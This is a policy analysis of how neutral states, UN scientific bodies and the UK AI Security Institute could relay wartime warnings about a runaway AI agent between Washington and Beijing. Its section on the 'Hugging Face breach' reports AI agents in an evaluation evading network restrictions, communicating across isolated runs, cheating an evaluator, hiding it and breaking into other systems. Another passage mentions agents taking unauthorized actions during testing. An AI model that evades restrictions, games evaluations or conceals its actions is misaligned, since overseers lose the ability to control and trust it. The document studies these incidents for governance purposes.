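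In June Switzerland provided the venue. On June 17 its government approved army protection and a temporary airspace closure for a meeting at the Bürgenstock, a resort above Lake Lucerne, which the mediators and both belligerents had proposed. The belligerents were due to sign a memorandum there on June 19, but they signed it on June 17. Violence in Lebanon delayed the implementation talks until June 21.

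US Vice President J.D. Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led the delegations to the talks in Switzerland, which Pakistan and Qatar mediated. Axios' *Inside U.S.-Iran talks in Switzerland* (2026) reports 18 hours of negotiation. The two sides set up a high-level committee and agreed on a roadmap to a final deal within 60 days. FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026) describes the Swiss role as "facilitator." Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis attributed both sides' trust in Switzerland to its nearly half a century as protecting power. He may be right, although Switzerland also offered a defensible mountain site outside the war zone.

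By early July the negotiators had moved to Doha, where they agreed on a channel for reporting and recording violations of the memorandum, according to Agence France-Presse's *Trump sees progress as US and Iran hold talks in Qatar* (2026). The channel was the closest thing in the war to an incident line, but it came too late or did too little to prevent renewed fighting. In an interview relayed by Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, recalled that fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, which would be almost exactly when the channel was agreed.

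The 60 days ended on August 17 without a deal. In late September the two sides exchanged messages through mediators at the UN General Assembly. CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) described these as their first talks in months. Ravid's *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat* (2026) reported on September 29 that neither side would change its position. Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026) reported that Iranian negotiators left another round of talks in Doha on November 1 and that a draft proposal was circulating the next day.

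On December 5 Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible if Washington was serious. The same day an Iranian naval commander insisted that the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). Nine months of talks through go-betweens had produced a ceasefire and a memorandum, but no final settlement.

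### What Singapore offers

Singapore has hosted people who would not meet elsewhere. Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in November 2015, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides of the Taiwan Strait since 1949, and Trump met Kim Jong Un there in June 2018. Singapore has working relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its officials use English and Mandarin every day, which would help avoid translation trouble like that of 1945.

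Singapore has also hosted talks on AI safety. On April 26, 2025, its government brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May.

The consensus divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, which includes monitoring them and intervening when something goes wrong. It also identifies areas where competitors have a common interest in sharing results, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The research on control is the most relevant to a runaway agent. If American and Chinese engineers already use the same methods to detect one and shut it down, a warning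 can be shorter because it needs less explanation.

The meeting worked partly because it required little of governments. The participants agreed on research questions, but they signed nothing that bound a state and set up no alert procedure, and no one had to reveal how a particular model behaved. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organize the meeting, told Wired that Singapore gets along with both East and West and, because it won't build advanced AI itself, has an interest in getting the countries that will to talk to each other. Singapore would still have that interest in wartime.

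Singapore has no experience of representing warring states to each other, whereas the Swiss foreign ministry has procedures, encrypted links and diplomats who have done the job before. Singapore would have to improvise, although Pakistan's example in 2026 suggests that experience matters less than access. Singapore's location could be a bigger problem. Qatar stopped mediating while Iranian missiles were falling on it, and a war over Taiwan would disrupt the sea lanes Singapore depends on. Singapore also lets American warships and aircraft use its bases, which Beijing might hold against it.

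### Would a "swing state" still have influence in a war?

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics offers a theory of why countries like Singapore matter in AI. Even the developers of a large model cannot fully explain its outputs, so governments rely instead on procedures such as certification, audits and disclosure rules. Tran argues that when the United States and China cannot check each other's AI, a third country with trusted procedures can certify systems for both and translate between their rules. Tran calls these countries technological swing states, meaning capable middle powers that have not fully committed to either camp.

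Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays its commitments because its chip industry depends on both American equipment and Chinese customers. Singapore follows what Tran calls "selective alignment," cooperating with the United States, China and the European Union on particular tasks without joining any of their blocs. It has this flexibility because its strengths are in data governance, cybersecurity and standards, which are easier to rearrange than chip factories. Much of Southeast Asia's data also passes through Singapore's cables and data centers, so its rules have influence beyond its borders.

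The evidence for all this comes from peacetime rivalry, and Tran does not discuss armed conflict. The theory assumes that the two powers need each other, and that each would rather tolerate a country's ties with the other than lose that country as a partner. War would weaken both conditions. Sanctions would cut much of the trade that gives a swing state its bargaining power, and a power at war would be less patient with a partner that avoided taking sides. Even in peace, a swing state's position is fragile. Tran recounts that South Korean chipmakers needed American waivers to keep supplying their plants in China, and that the Trump administration signaled in mid-2025 that it might revoke them.

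Ambiguity is the bigger difficulty. Tran considers it an asset because a country that has not chosen a side can bargain with both. But a wartime messenger needs to be predictable, so that both belligerents know beforehand what it will refuse to do. The Swiss decisions on American overflights helped in this respect because Tehran could see that Switzerland was following a rule. A country that gained its influence by being ambiguous would have to give that up to become a good messenger.

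Tran's point about verification does apply in wartime. The belligerents would be even less able to check each other's AI, so a trusted third party would be more valuable if one survived. Singapore's cables and data centers might also give it an advantage over Switzerland. If the runaway agent were spreading through cloud services, it would probably turn up in Singapore, and engineers there could confirm the symptoms on their own machines, giving Beijing evidence that did not come from Washington. This reasoning is untested, and Beijing might doubt the evidence because American companies run many of those data centers.

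Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim that a central position in a network automatically brings influence. The study is most useful for explaining why Singapore could do preparatory work before a war, and less useful for judging what Singapore could do once one had begun.

### Diplomats and technical warnings

The chief objection to using neutral states is that their diplomats can carry a technical warning but cannot judge it. An ambassador who received the American note about the agent could not tell whether the file names in it were right, whether the list left out something important, or whether the story of an escaped test made sense. Grässli could understand the messages he delivered in 1945, but a Swiss ambassador in Beijing might not understand this note and could not answer even the first question Chinese officials asked about it.

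Part of the problem is clerical. Engineers often identify a malicious file by its hash, a fingerprint that is 64 characters long in one common format. If someone miscopies one character from a fax, the hash won't match the file. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a standard electronic form that checks for copying errors, which diplomats could pass on without understanding its contents.

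The usual reply to the remaining objections is that the neutral state could attach experts. Switzerland already provides experts in another field through Spiez Laboratory, a government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which analyzes samples for the international body that polices the chemical weapons ban. This role has also made the laboratory a target. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had apparently planned to travel on to Switzerland to target it. A Swiss team holding the logs of a failed American AI test would attract at least as much attention from foreign intelligence services.

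Switzerland has no laboratory of comparable standing for AI, but it has capable researchers. In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open language model they trained themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute already belongs to the Network, so the government has testers available, but Beijing might see them as partners of the American and British institutes.

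The United States and China have accepted neutral inspectors before. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 created a commission of Swiss, Swedish, Polish and Czechoslovak officers to check that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. The American-led UN Command chose the Swiss and the Swedes, and the Chinese and North Korean commanders chose the other two. The members soon split according to which side had chosen them, and in 1956 the UN Command expelled the inspection teams from the South. If each belligerent picked half of an AI panel, the panel might deadlock in the same way, which could delay an urgent warning about a spreading AI agent.

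Experts would be more useful as interpreters than as judges. They could check that a warning was complete, rephrase Chinese engineers' questions so that the American company could answer them, and look for the agent on Swiss or Singaporean networks. They would not need to rule on whether the release was an accident, which is seldom clear from code alone. A go-between that called one belligerent's account false would probably lose that belligerent's consent, and the channel would close. The go-between should also send the warning before any expert comment. In 2020 Leitner delivered the American message within hours, and a technical review would have taken up most of that time.

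The neutral state would have to pick these experts and clear them with both governments in advance. The Geneva summit of June 2027, the next in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, is an obvious occasion, since Switzerland as host will deal with both delegations for months beforehand. Swiss officials could use that time to settle small matters such as the form of an alert, the names of a few technical contacts, and which Chinese and American offices a Swiss diplomat may approach directly under Article 41. Nobody would have to call this war planning, since the same arrangements would help if the incident channel broke down in peacetime.

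The summits have mostly produced voluntary declarations, which the two powers do not always both sign. China signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but the United States refused. Much would also depend on whom the two governments sent, since officials like those China sent to the 2024 talks in Geneva could not have filled in a technical form.

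## Scientific bodies: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Scientists might be able to assess a technical warning, which an ambassador can only pass on, and they could give their findings to both sides at once. If American and Chinese officials read the same assessment by researchers who answer to neither government, neither side has to rely on the enemy's word. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN panel with Yoshua Bengio, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that "science gave us a common language that politics often can't" (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

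Publication also has an advantage over a private note. The UN panel gives its assessments to all member states at the same time, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Officials in Beijing and Washington would each know what the other side had read, and know that the other side knew the same about them. That could calm two enemies who each suspect the other of planning to exploit an accident. This is conjecture, since no belligerents have yet relied on a scientific panel in this way.

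### Who writes the reports

The General Assembly set up the UN panel on August 26, 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The current panel has two American and two Chinese members. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any interests that might affect their impartiality.

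The panel's members control the text. For the *Preliminary Report* (2026), they split into seven working groups, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, also open to all members, settled urgent questions.

No government approves the result. By contrast, governments go through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s summary for policymakers line by line, and each round of its assessments takes six or seven years. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts how this difference came about. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some link to the AI panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

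Line-by-line approval by governments would give a finding more weight in both capitals, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to disown later. It would also let either belligerent block the finding. The UN panel's members could publish during a war without asking Washington or Beijing, but neither government has promised to stand by what they write.

Because the panel needs consensus, a warning it issues in wartime will probably also understate what some of its members believe. Ressa told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." She said agreement across national lines had come remarkably easily, but that the most contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation.

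The Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and each government that attended could nominate an adviser. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first edition, gave the chair the final say on wording. Advisers who still disagreed could ask for a footnote. In the 2026 edition, the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the chair, Bengio, kept ultimate responsibility. The UK AI Security Institute shared the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

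| | UN panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | The Secretary-General recommends 40, and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers |
| Who controls the text | The members, by consensus | The chair and the writers |
| How often it appears | Every year, with short briefs whenever the members see a need | January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates in between |
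| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |

Both groups review evidence that other people have gathered. Neither has inspectors, and neither can demand a company's logs.

### The limit to the non-military domain

The General Assembly resolution that created the panel confined the panel's work to "the non-military domain". *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a resolution the Assembly had adopted eight months earlier, excludes the civilian domain. It is therefore unclear which part of the UN would handle an accident that begins in one domain and spreads to the other.

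In a war over Taiwan, either government could call the runaway agent from the opening case a military matter and tell the panel to stay out, even though the agent escaped from a company. The leading American AI companies would probably be working for the Pentagon, and the shipping software through which the agent spread might be moving military supplies. The Assembly did not define "military", so the panel's members would have to decide for themselves how far to go.

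The panel's members could probably still describe how the agent behaves and how to contain it. It would be harder for them to say whether an American agency released the agent on purpose, the question that matters most to Beijing. Answering it would mean assessing a military operation, which the Assembly told them not to do.

In practice the boundary has already softened a little. In September 2026 the members suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and two days later Bengio briefed the Security Council at a meeting on AI and international security. Both governments tolerated this in peacetime. In a war, either government would already have a legal objection to any finding it disliked.

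The International AI Safety Report defines its scope by a technology, general-purpose AI, and discusses cyberattacks by groups linked to states. This scope gives it more room to address conflict, but it has never investigated an attack by one government on another.

### The Hugging Face breach, May to September 2026

The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is the closest thing so far to an international scientific verdict on a runaway AI agent. According to the panel's page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

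OpenAI staff saw models escaping from their closed test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the agents later broke into Hugging Face, staff did not notice for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

Hugging Face reported an intrusion in mid-July. On July 21, about a week later, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). A Chinese ministry that suffered a similar intrusion during a war might not wait a week before deciding who had attacked it.

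OpenAI published a fuller account on August 26. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also investigated and published its findings. On September 21 the UN panel released its brief, as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. That was 62 days after OpenAI's first disclosure.

The members drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. They judged that stopping this incident did not show that people would keep control of more capable agents. Their immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He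 said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory."

The members also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is an argument for sharing information about incidents internationally. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle incidents, but made no recommendations and left the choice to governments.

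A wartime go-between would need to relay confidential alerts, and the panel neither received nor passed on any. By the time the brief appeared, the intrusion was over and both companies had published their accounts. The brief is evidence that 40 scientists from around the world can agree on what happened in an AI accident within about two months. That is quick for an international scientific body, but an agent that copies itself between machines could do its damage in hours.

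A panel could still be useful after the emergency. Beijing might hold back at first and then want an explanation it could check, and it would find a published assessment easier to accept than a second American note.

The panel could write its brief only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. In a war, the US government would have strong reasons to stop an American company from describing how its most capable model broke into other people's systems. If it did, the panel would have almost nothing to review.

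OpenAI's interpretation also changed over the summer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In a war, Washington would have to send an alert based on the first interpretation. If a scientific body contradicted that interpretation two months later, Beijing might conclude that the alert had been a lie.

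### Objections to the brief and the panel

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief's whole approach. They are AI policy researchers connected with Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They regard the breach as an ordinary failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They argue that the system did not malfunction, because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving its agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few rules. Treating this as a mystery about the model, they say, shifts the blame away from the people who built it. They would rely on corporate liability, which can apply without settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

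They also accuse the panel of reading too much into the text the agents produced. The members wrote, for example, that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that such text shows only what is plausible given the model's training and context, and that nobody should infer intentions from it.

The panel had anticipated some of this. Its members wrote in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behavior and do not imply humanlike minds. They also traced that behavior to companies' deliberate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. In their press release, they called neglected cybersecurity "the default interpretation." They discussed liability but thought it was hard to apply to advanced AI because of questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for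 one firm to cover.

The critics are right that the members spent most of their effort on the model. But the two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless with a system that has also learned to cheat.

The dispute matters less to a belligerent than it might seem, because both the panel and its critics think the breach was unplanned, and that is what Beijing would most need to know. Chinese officials could still exploit the critics' version. If an American company saw its agents escaping and let the test run, and the system did what its builders set it up to do, a hostile reader could call the result reckless, or even convenient.

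Other objections concern the panel's independence. In July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It had not published its members' declarations of interest or explained how it settles disagreements. They added that the panel had criticized companies for testing their own models and then relied heavily on evidence from those companies. They found no sign that anyone had captured the panel, but they asked whether governments filter its work. In September the panel answered part of that question by stating that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval."

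Four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 25, 2026) alleges that the panel has close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. No one has shown that these links affected the brief, which is unflattering to OpenAI. In a war, however, Chinese officials who wanted to dismiss a finding about an American company could quote Byline Times, a British newspaper. They could also point out that Japan, one of the panel's three government funders, hosts American bases and might be fighting alongside the United States.

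### How Washington and Beijing have treated the two bodies

The Assembly had adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus, but when the 40 proposed members came up for approval in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China. The American delegate invoked sovereignty and urged the UN to concentrate on "core missions" such as peace and security. China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

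Ukraine's vote may be a better guide to wartime attitudes. Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, supported the creation of the panel but abstained in the vote on its members. Its delegate cited "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated and, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, said this person helped run a leading Russian state-owned bank. In a war over Taiwan, Washington might have similar reservations about the panel's two Chinese members, and Beijing about the two Americans.

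The United States has also withdrawn its support from the Safety Report. The first edition, in January 2025, named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final text, as Bengio confirmed. China did back it. It is unclear whether Washington objected to the contents or was retreating from international agreements, as it did in January 2026 when it left the World Health Organization.

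Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped during the war and the UN panel concluded that the escape was an accident. An American official who wanted to believe this could point out that Washington's recorded objections concern the UN's mandate, not the quality of the science, and that engineers in the US government would know some of the Americans who worked on the Safety Report. Rejecting the finding would be easier, because China voted for the panel and the United States voted against it, so nobody in Washington would have to explain why they were ignoring it.

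An official could not use one body to confirm the other's findings. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a skeptic would see his influence on both. This overlap would matter in Beijing too, because Bengio is Canadian and Canada is an American ally.

Chinese officials would start out more favorable, having backed both bodies, but that support has required little of them so far. Neither body has published anything about a Chinese accident comparable to the brief on OpenAI. Beijing's reaction to such a brief would be better evidence of its attitude than its vote was.

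The disagreement surfaced again at the Security Council on September 23. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share emerging threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the American position as a rejection of international controls, while China called for shared governance. Two days later Washington and Beijing announced their own incident channel, which suggests that the United States objects more to using the UN to share incident information than to sharing it.

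### The Secretary-General's good offices

The UN can carry private messages between enemies through the Secretary-General's good offices, which are separate from the panel. In practice, the Secretary-General telephones leaders, sends envoys and passes on what each side wants the other to hear. This practice rests partly on Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council, and mostly on decades of precedent. The Secretary-General does not need the Council's permission to offer good offices, which would matter a great deal in a US–China war because both countries have a veto there.

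A Secretary-General has already carried out such a mission between these two countries. In November 1954 China announced that it had convicted 11 American airmen of spying. Chinese forces had captured them after shooting down their bomber during the Korean War. The General Assembly condemned the convictions and asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to seek the men's release. The People's Republic had no seat at the UN, but Hammarskjöld flew to Beijing in January 1955 and met Premier Zhou Enlai. He told Zhou that he came under his own authority as Secretary-General rather than on behalf of the Assembly. Diplomats later called this the Peking formula.

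China released the airmen that August and told Hammarskjöld the timing was a gift for his fiftieth birthday. American and Chinese ambassadors had just begun direct talks in Geneva, so he may not deserve all the credit. Still, Beijing had received him despite having good reason to see the UN as an enemy, since American-led forces had fought China in Korea under the UN flag.

Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, set a closer precedent for an AI emergency. On October 24, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he sent the same appeal to Kennedy and Khrushchev, asking them to suspend the blockade and the arms shipments while they talked. The next day he asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the blockade and Kennedy to avoid a confrontation at sea, and both agreed. A Secretary-General could likewise send both belligerents the same message about a runaway AI agent, asking each to hold its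 fire for a few days.

The office has no engineers to check such a text. A Secretary-General could ask individual scientists, including panel members, to advise privately. They would be working for the Secretary-General, so the panel's public role and its limit to non-military matters would not apply. No Secretary-General appears to have tried this with AI. If the arrangement leaked, those scientists would find it harder to return to the panel as neutral assessors.

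On November 23, António Guterres, whose term ends on December 31, 2026, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). An independent overseer might have the power to examine AI systems directly, whereas the panel can only read about them. But Trump had spoken in Shenzhen a few days earlier against global regulation of AI, and a framework that excluded the United States would be of little use in a US–China war.

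The campaign could also make the Secretary-General a less welcome messenger. Washington might hesitate to give a sensitive note about an AI accident to someone who would cite the accident as proof that the world needs the oversight Washington opposes. Guterres's successor will have to decide how hard to press the proposal, probably before the Assembly reviews its digital agreements in 2027 and considers whether the panel should continue.

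### The nuclear inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has kept technical experts on the front line in Ukraine for years. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in the country's south, the largest in Europe, on March 4, 2022. Ukrainian staff kept running it under Russian guard, and each side soon accused the other of shelling the site.

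The agency needed Ukraine's consent, because it recognizes the plant as Ukrainian, and Russia's cooperation, because Russian soldiers controlled the site. Getting both took six months. In June 2022 Ukraine's nuclear company objected to a visit, saying it would legitimize the occupation. The two governments then argued about the route, since arriving through Russian-held territory would imply that the plant was Russia's. On August 19 Vladimir Putin dropped his objection to a route through Ukrainian-held land. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, led a team across the front line on September 1, and two experts stayed after the rest left.

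The experts had consent to enter the plant but could not go everywhere in it. In July 2023, after Ukraine claimed that Russia had placed explosives on the reactor buildings, they asked to inspect the roofs. In early August the Russians let them onto the roofs of two of the six units, where they found no explosives. Around the start of 2024, the Russians kept them out of three reactor halls for two weeks.

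Rotating the team was a continual problem. In February 2025 fighting forced the agency to cancel a changeover, and the replacements eventually came in through Russian-held territory, over Ukraine's protests.

The agency published what its experts saw in hundreds of short updates, but it did not say who was firing. In a September 2022 report, it described shell damage and military vehicles inside the turbine halls, and called for a protection zone around the plant. Russia's UN ambassador complained that the report did not blame Ukraine for the shelling. When drones struck the site in April 2024, the experts confirmed the damage, including a hit on the dome of one reactor, but again did not say who was responsible. The agency's refusal to assign blame annoyed both governments, but its experts probably could not have stayed otherwise.

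The protection zone never came about, but the agency did better with smaller requests. The plant lost its outside power supply on September 23, 2025, and had to cool its reactors with diesel generators. The agency, a technical body, mediated local ceasefires between the two armies so that crews could repair the lines, while fighting continued elsewhere. Power returned a month later.

The agency had large advantages over any AI body. Both belligerents had been members for decades, and its inspectors knew the plant from before the war. PassBlue's critical essay *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) traces the agency's origins to the 1950s, when Washington and Moscow each decided it was better to be able to see into the other's nuclear activities. The agency can also relay warnings under the 1986 convention on early notification, which governments wrote within months of the Chernobyl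 disaster. The convention requires a state whose nuclear accident could spread radiation abroad to inform the countries at risk, either directly or through the agency. The United States and China have both joined it. Neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report has a similar treaty.

The agency's rule of describing damage without assigning blame would only partly work for AI. Inspectors who followed it could tell both governments how a runaway agent behaves and whether a cleanup had worked. But they could not say whether someone had released it deliberately, so they could not reassure either government about intent.

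Access would be harder too. A power plant is in one place, behind one set of guards, so the agency needed to persuade only two governments. A runaway agent could be on servers in a dozen countries, and inspectors would need permission from each government and from the companies that owned the servers.

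## Allied institutions: the UK and the network of safety institutes

The nuclear inspectors at Zaporizhzhia knew the plant before the war. The people with comparable knowledge of AI are government testers who examine the leading companies' models, often before release. An American ally's testers would be a less neutral go-between, but they would understand the message. Chinese engineers who received a list of symptoms would want to know which version of the agent it described and what the agent does when someone tries to shut it down, and a tester who had run similar agents could tell them.

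The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate. The British government set it up in 2023, and Bloomberg considers it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### What British testers can see

By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers tried to get around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defenses based on what they found.

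Some of the institute's work is close to the opening case. In April 2026 it published results from testing the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's most capable model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). In August the testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions in the lab.

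If the American company sent its logs to London, the institute's testers could run the same model in a closed environment, see what traces it left, and correct the list of symptoms before anyone passed it to Beijing. This is an inference from peacetime testing, and there is no public record of the institute doing it for an escaped agent. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so it would see the logs only if the company chose to send them and Washington did not object.

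### The American counterpart

The institute's closest partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has had its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

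British and American testers who had worked on the same model could quickly compare their accounts of an escape. But the closer they work together, the harder it is to present the British institute as a separate source.

CAISI may also not be the office that matters in an emergency. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, the federal government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, while NIST only advises. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has worked closely with the National Security Agency for decades, so London would still be able to reach the agencies in charge. But Beijing would hardly regard an opinion that came through the two countries' intelligence services as neutral.

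### Access on American terms

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "by any foreign national," as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Cameron Kerry of Brookings called this an embargo. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the reversal as part of a volatile approach that undercuts safety work around the world.

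As worded, the order covered every British citizen at the institute. Some organizations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about 200 early users, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. One of them was Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. It is unclear whether the British institute also kept access, but even if it did, its testers would have had the preview but not the newer models.

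Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations on September 1 and did not give it to the British institute for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presented this as Anthropic's own decision. It looked more like government policy after Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies," as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

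On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all, and said London had worked closely with Washington to get it. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

All this happened in peacetime, between close allies, over models that were working as their makers intended. If a model escaped during a war, American officials would have much stronger reasons to keep foreigners away from it.

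A government that wanted British testers to support its warning would have to show them something, so it is unlikely to cut them off completely. But it would choose what they saw, and could send logs from the failed test while leaving out what the same model had been doing for the Pentagon. The testers could then mislead Beijing even if they honestly confirmed everything they had seen.

If the accident involved a Chinese agent, British testers might be able to run the underlying model without anyone's permission, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. The UK might then know more about a Chinese agent than the US would let it disclose about an American one. That knowledge would help the US government decide whether to believe a Chinese warning, but it would not make China more inclined to use the UK as a go-between.

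### How Britain has dealt with China on AI

Britain has made more effort than most American allies to include China in AI safety talks. It invited China to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, despite objections from politicians including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that their risks were best addressed through international cooperation.

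On the second day, a smaller group of governments met with the companies to agree on testing models before and after release. The United States and Singapore were in that group, but China was not. British officials have mostly kept to this division since, discussing risks with China and testing models with allies. The Safety Report, whose secretariat they share, is part of the discussions, since its Chinese adviser comments on published evidence and does not test models.

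British and Chinese officials also held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on May 20, 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, and Chris Jones of the British foreign ministry chaired it, according to the Chinese ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four other Chinese bodies sent officials, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry ministry. The two sides agreed to pursue practical cooperation on safe AI development, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025). MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) dates a dialogue with the same two chairs to May 20, 2026. This was either a second round or the first one with the wrong date.

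For an urgent warning, who attended the meeting matters more than what the communiqué said. A British diplomat with a technical alert would know which department to call, and that department has already met with the agencies that would have to act. But as far as public accounts show, the two governments did not agree on any procedure for alerts.

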